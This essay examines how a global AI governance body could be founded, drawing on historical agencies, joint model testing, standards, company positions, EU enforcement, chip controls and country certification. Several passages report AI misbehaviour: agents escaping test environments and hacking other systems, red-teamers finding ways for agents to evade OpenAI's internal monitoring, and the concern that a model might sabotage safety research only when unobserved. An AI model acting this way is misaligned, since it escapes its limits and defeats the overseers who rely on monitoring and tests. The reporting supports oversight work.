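The delegates who wrote the 1865 telegraph treaty copied most of it from older agreements, so a useful way to judge earlier practice in AI is by how much of it founders could copy into a new text.

The founders would have a reasonable amount of existing work on reporting to build on. The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, asks companies to report on how they manage AI risks, and the G7 updated its reporting framework in May 2026. The OECD has its 2019 principles and a taxonomy of AI incidents. California requires reports on four categories of risk and has worked with New York on a common definition of an incident. But the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the Hiroshima process, which is a poor sign for an effort only three years old.

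Nine countries and the EU formed a network of government institutes for AI testing in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the new executive order puts other agencies in the lead on early access, and Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect. European standards bodies have approved their first standard to support the AI Act. In July a Chinese government-backed academy launched a separate initiative to pool evaluation methods worldwide.

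The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which countries outside Europe can join. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states (Council of Europe (2025)). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. That counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. The treaty would give founders some language on rights, but it was not meant to limit what frontier models can do.

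The seven years since the OECD principles may be long enough to prepare for a global AI body. Codex copied the method of a dairy committee that had started only three years before the FAO Conference created the commission. A bigger problem is that the work is split between one group centred on the G7 and the OECD and another centred on China. The two regional telegraph unions merged quickly in 1865 because both already used Morse. Participants in the July discussion thought American and Chinese standards for AI agents might diverge, and each year of using separate standards would make a later merger harder.

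The founders of a global AI body could draw on a moderate amount of earlier practice for reporting and testing, but they would have to invent almost everything for limits, as the planners of atomic control did in 1946.

### Do the older agencies mislead?

Some critics think these comparisons are misleading. *International AI Institutions* makes the most careful case, arguing that states now tend to stretch existing rules and organisations instead of creating new ones, that the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties, and that international organisations may matter less than they once did. A founder who followed the 1944 model would therefore be using methods that governments have largely given up.

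WAICO is a possible counterexample to this view. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 governments signed a formal agreement within a year. The critics could reply that China is the only leading AI power among the signatories, and that the signatories gave up very little. The review itself suggests that current attention to AI may make conditions better for new institutions than in past years, and that a new body may be better placed to handle a new technology.

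Guterres also objected in Barbados that power, which used to shift among countries, is now moving from states to a few companies and people, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War are not equipped for that. The 1906 radio convention is a partial answer, because governments overrode Marconi's company. But those governments licensed its stations, and most governments today have no comparable control over a model that a foreign company trains and runs abroad.

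The objection supported by figures is that a global AI body working at ICAO's pace would be too slow. The UN panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. An ICAO standard takes about two years from proposal to adoption. In that time, task length would increase between elevenfold and 64-fold, so a safety threshold that took as long to adopt would describe agents that nobody used any more.

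The older agencies dealt with a milder form of this problem by putting technical details in regulations that officials could change easily, not in the treaty. An AI treaty could specify who must test and report, and leave the tests to engineers who revise them every few months. That would help a body that writes test methods much more than one that sets limits, because every revision of a limit would reopen the argument over who has to stop.

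## Whether frontier AI can be measured, and who would enforce its rules

In autumn 2024, government institutes in three countries gave the same AI model the same school maths problems and got scores that differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The institutes found the cause and fixed it within weeks. An international rule about what models may do would depend on similar scores from tests that are much harder to run. It would also depend on whether AI companies accepted it and on who would punish those that broke it.

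### What the existing standards cover

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which to follow. Probably the best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in it and notes that it covers a company's processes, leaving laws, contracts or context to define which risks are unacceptable. In principle, a developer could be certified and still release a dangerous model, as long as its procedures were in order.

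International standards and EU law differ even on management procedures. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all the quality management that the EU's AI Act requires, partly because the Act and ISO define risk differently. European standards bodies therefore set out to write a separate standard.

Other work comes closer to measuring models. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an ISO/IEC standard on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). InDiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States and China, were due at the meeting to discuss it. In June an American committee asked for contributors to a standard on managing the risks of frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

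China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors, according to its market regulator (People's Daily, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). The count provides little information about frontier models. But ISO's AI committee is one of the few places where American and Chinese experts already work on the same texts.

None of the published standards sets a test that a frontier model must pass. In some industries, developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that their system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that car makers can base their safety cases on an ISO standard, and that frontier AI lacks such standards.

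### Three joint tests

The network of government testing institutes, founded in 2024, had published three joint tests by November 2026. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Joint test | What the institutes tested | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model on maths, reading and languages | 9.4 points between two institutes on reading |
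| February 2025 | Two open models' safeguards in ten languages | An AI judge and human raters differed on 18.9% of Japanese answers |
| Mid-2025 | AI agents on fraud, data leaks and hacking | An AI judge and human raters differed on about 28% of cases |

In the 2024 test, the American institute measured the model's maths score at 96.4%, the British institute at 94.8% and the Singaporean institute at 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The three compared code and transcripts and found that they differed in how long they let the model's answers run and in how their software picked out the final answer. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, leaving 1.6 points between the highest and lowest scores.

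The American institute scored the model at 82.7 on the reading test, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This gap had a different cause: the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions. Nobody had made a mistake. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of hacking ability, the same spread would mean that the United States regulated this model while Britain and Singapore did not. Sharing code can't settle this, because the three governments would first have to agree on how hard a tester should try to raise a model's score.

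In the language test, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, asked an AI model to judge the answers, and had people check its judgements. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI's and the people's judgements differed by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the tested model gave harmful information after a warning, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Differences in national law also caused problems. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers considered it invalid because the copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

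Agents were even harder to score. The *International joint testing exercise*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two AI judges disagreed with human raters about 23% and 28% of the time on average. If human raters pass 40% of an agent's attempts and a judge disagrees with them on 28%, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 12% to 68%. In most languages, the judges were too lenient. In the hacking part of the exercise, faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so some failures may be due to the test rather than the agent.

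The institutes ran these exercises to find such problems, so the disagreements don't mean that the work failed. But researchers outside the network found similar problems. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic scorers to 2,160 agent runs and concluded that the scorers were not interchangeable measures of success.

In July 2026 the network completed its first agreed guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings comparable and getting the best performance out of a model, which is where the 2024 reading scores went wrong.

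The network has two weaknesses as a starting point for a global system. China is not a member, and the United States, which co-led the 2024 test, is not listed as a participant in the later two. Members also have unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but they found no record of Kenya running a model. A country that doesn't run the models itself has to trust other countries' results.

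### Why a safety result is hard to transfer

An aviation authority can accept a foreign certificate for an aircraft type because every aircraft of that type follows the same design, and engineers can calculate how a wing will behave under a given load. An AI model's behaviour depends much more on how it is set up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showing that on some agent tasks, changing how testers prompt and equip a model affects results more than switching to a newer version.

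A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A government that tested only with the standard set-up would have underestimated what OpenAI's customers might get from the model.

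A finding that a model is safe is weaker than a finding that it is dangerous, because testers may not have found the prompts that elicit dangerous behavior. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a tester who makes 1,000 such requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If users make ten million such requests a day, the model will fail about 1,000 times a day.

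Unlike an aircraft wing, a model may notice that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no case in which any of four leading models sabotaged safety research. But it warns that the tests covered few scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

A certified AI system can also change after release. Users connect models to new tools, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, can train it further. Companies also have a reason to raise scores without improving the quality the scores are meant to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks become distorted once firms optimise for them, and that aviation deals with similar pressures through mandatory disclosure, independent audits and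 incident reports. Aviation never relied on certificates alone, and a body for AI would probably need reports of what goes wrong in use at least as much as tests.

### A test that aged in eight months

An ICAO Standard takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption, and states then have at least three months to disapprove it, so it takes effect about 27 months after it is proposed. When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, although people could solve all of it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard set-up, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

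Suppose experts had proposed in March that any model scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-3 must undergo extra safety tests. At ICAO's pace, the rule would take effect in June 2028, at least 19 months after two models had passed that score. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning, not danger, and hacking or biological skills may improve at a different rate. But a global AI body can't know in advance which skill will improve suddenly.

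Some rules remain useful even if they take years to adopt. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a catalogue entry for the European version of the 2023 management standard, lists publication for January 2028, about four years after the original. That delay is inconvenient but does little harm, because good record-keeping changes slowly. A duty to test models before release would hold up equally well, but a pass mark for those tests would go out of date sooner. Even the testing network's voluntary guidance took about 20 months from the network's founding.

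Agreed measures exist for how firms manage AI and are emerging for how governments test it, but there are none for deciding whether a model is too dangerous. A body that wrote test methods could start without such measures, since the weather services and Codex worked out much of their measurement after they began. A body that enforced limits would have more difficulty, because tests that miss half the violations halve p, the chance of being caught, in the compliance condition C < p × L.

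### What the companies want

Several heads of AI companies have asked for a body with power over their business, unlike the shipowners of 1948, who feared one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) has the most detailed plan. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

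Not everyone in the industry agrees. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would use the rules to keep out competitors.

The charge has some force, because a fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on smaller firms. If safety testing costs $20 million a year whatever a firm's size, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Rules can reduce this problem by covering only the largest training runs. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a handful of companies can afford such runs and that compliance would be a small part of their cost. This approach protects start-ups that stay small, but not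 a challenger that is about to catch up with the largest companies.

The companies' support also fits the racing example. A firm that slows down alone loses customers, so it has good reason to want a law that slows everyone, whether it is worried about the danger or about its rivals. We can't tell these motives apart from what companies say, so a better test is whether a company accepts rules that could embarrass it.

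The companies are also planning their own standards body, based on an idea from Hassabis. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on this with Anthropic and Google (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Airlines did something similar in 1945 when they founded IATA, which became in effect a fare cartel, so governments should want a say in who writes the AI companies' standards and who can join the body.

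### Evaluators inside the companies

In September more than 100 experts signed an open letter asking frontier AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators would have the same access as senior employees, keep full editorial control, be protected from retaliation and take no payment that depends on their findings (Human Resources Director, *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says*, 2026).

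Two companies have since done part of what the letter asked for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Neither company gives evaluators the full editorial control that the letter asked for.

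Access of this kind uncovers problems. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid that system. When the testing began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. An outsider with only the public version of a model would have had little chance of finding these problems.

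But both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily. ICAO's audits also began as a voluntary programme, and became mandatory in 1999, more than 50 years after the agency was founded.

### Firms that would not be bound

Open-weight models pose a different problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is wider in hacking, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

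A 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's range, would use up a three-month lead if the open-weight developers kept working at the same speed. A 60-day wait would leave about a month of it. The estimate is rough because followers who learn from the leaders' models might also slow down. Still, it explains why American companies would want any slowdown to cover Chinese developers.

Industry backing is therefore stronger than it was for the shipping or trade bodies, but it comes from only part of the industry. The leading American companies support rules that would bind both them and their rivals, while the makers of the strongest open models have not offered comparable support. No government has the leverage over all of these firms that governments had over Marconi in 1906.

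### Europe's market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

Losing access to the European market is a much bigger threat to a company than a fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, and obeying a safety rule would cost it €2 billion in delayed sales. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, so breaking the rule would cost the company less even if it were certain to be caught. If it stood to lose a year of European sales, worth €10 billion, it would obey as long as the chance of being caught was above one in five.

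The first cases may come soon. In December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law is weakest during testing, when companies know least about what a new model can do.

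The EU's AI rules have no international standard behind them, unlike its bans on unsafe airlines. Fines under those rules would be closer to the EU's charge on foreign airlines' emissions, which it had to back down from, and the American government might react to them as it did to that charge.

### Chips

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few firms can make. According to Belfield, each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes an agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a registry of individually numbered chips, then add random audits, and later build features into the chips that help check how their owners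 use them.

Chips are much easier to count than risks, but chip counts are less informative than they used to be. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that all the main thresholds count only training calculations, although a model can also become more capable by doing more calculations per question after release. A capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ calculations in training might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, if the model does more calculations in use. Ansari also rates 20 ways of governing AI in use and finds none adequate against a technically strong state that runs the models itself.

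Export controls also can't recover chips that a country already owns, and they encourage it to make its own. The bigger difficulty is political. The United States leads in computing power and has influence over the chip trade, so it could restrict chip supplies to put pressure on China or smaller countries, but it is hard to see who would do the same to the United States.

### Certifying countries

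*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines market access and chips in one scheme. The scheme is modelled on ICAO, along with the UN's shipping agency and the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments check one another's anti-money-laundering laws.

| Step | What would happen | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| National rules | Governments license large models, the firms that train them and big data centres | The American framework rules out mandatory licensing |
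| Common standards | A new International AI Organization writes minimum rules with regulators and firms | Good rules may depend on trade secrets |
| Certification | The organisation checks each country's laws and enforcement and leaves firms to their own governments | Rival powers may use it to spy on or obstruct one another |
| Import bar | Members refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries | Software is harder to stop at a border than goods |
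| Export bar | Members refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries | Countries with their own chips lose less |
| Duty to enforce | A country keeps its certificate only if it applies both bars | If a large market leaves, others may follow |

National regulators would inspect their own companies, so the international staff would see fewer company secrets. A small country without a regulator could ask the organisation to check its firms. States usually hesitate to punish one another because each would rather leave the burden to others. The duty to enforce would give them a reason to act, because a state that failed to apply the bars would lose its own certificate.

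The scheme works only if enough countries join. Suppose a country sells goods worth 100 a year that contain AI, and meeting the standards would cost it 15. If certified countries buy 10% of those goods, staying out costs it 10 in lost sales, so it stays out. If they buy 20%, staying out costs it 20, so it joins, and its own market adds to the pressure on the next country. Membership can also shrink. If a member that buys 8% leaves, the remaining members buy only 12%, and the country has no reason to stay. Barrett and Dannenberg found this coordination game in their work on trade penalties.

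Checking the goods would also be difficult. A border laboratory can measure pesticide on grapes, but inspectors cannot tell from a machine tool which model helped design it. Customs officers would have to rely on paperwork from every firm in the supply chain, and a designer could run an open-weight model from an uncertified country on their own computer without any record of it.

Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. A country could challenge the trade bars at the WTO as unnecessary. Judges would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the bars help achieve it, how far they restrict trade and whether a milder measure was available. Trager and colleagues think the bars would probably pass if they worked, which depends on whether anyone can trace the AI in a product.

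The precedents only partly support the scheme. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the money-laundering rules rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they add that nobody can easily tell whether criminals launder less money. The aviation bans worked because the nine countries that failed the American checks in 1994 needed the American market much more than the United States needed theirs.

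Outside enforcement therefore exists for companies that sell in Europe, and might exist for small and middle-sized countries if enough large markets joined a certification scheme, but it does not exist for the United States or China. If the American government refused to license its developers, certified countries would have to bar goods made with American AI, and their own firms would lose access to many of the best models. Most of these countries would probably grant the United States an exception, and China would then ask for the same one.
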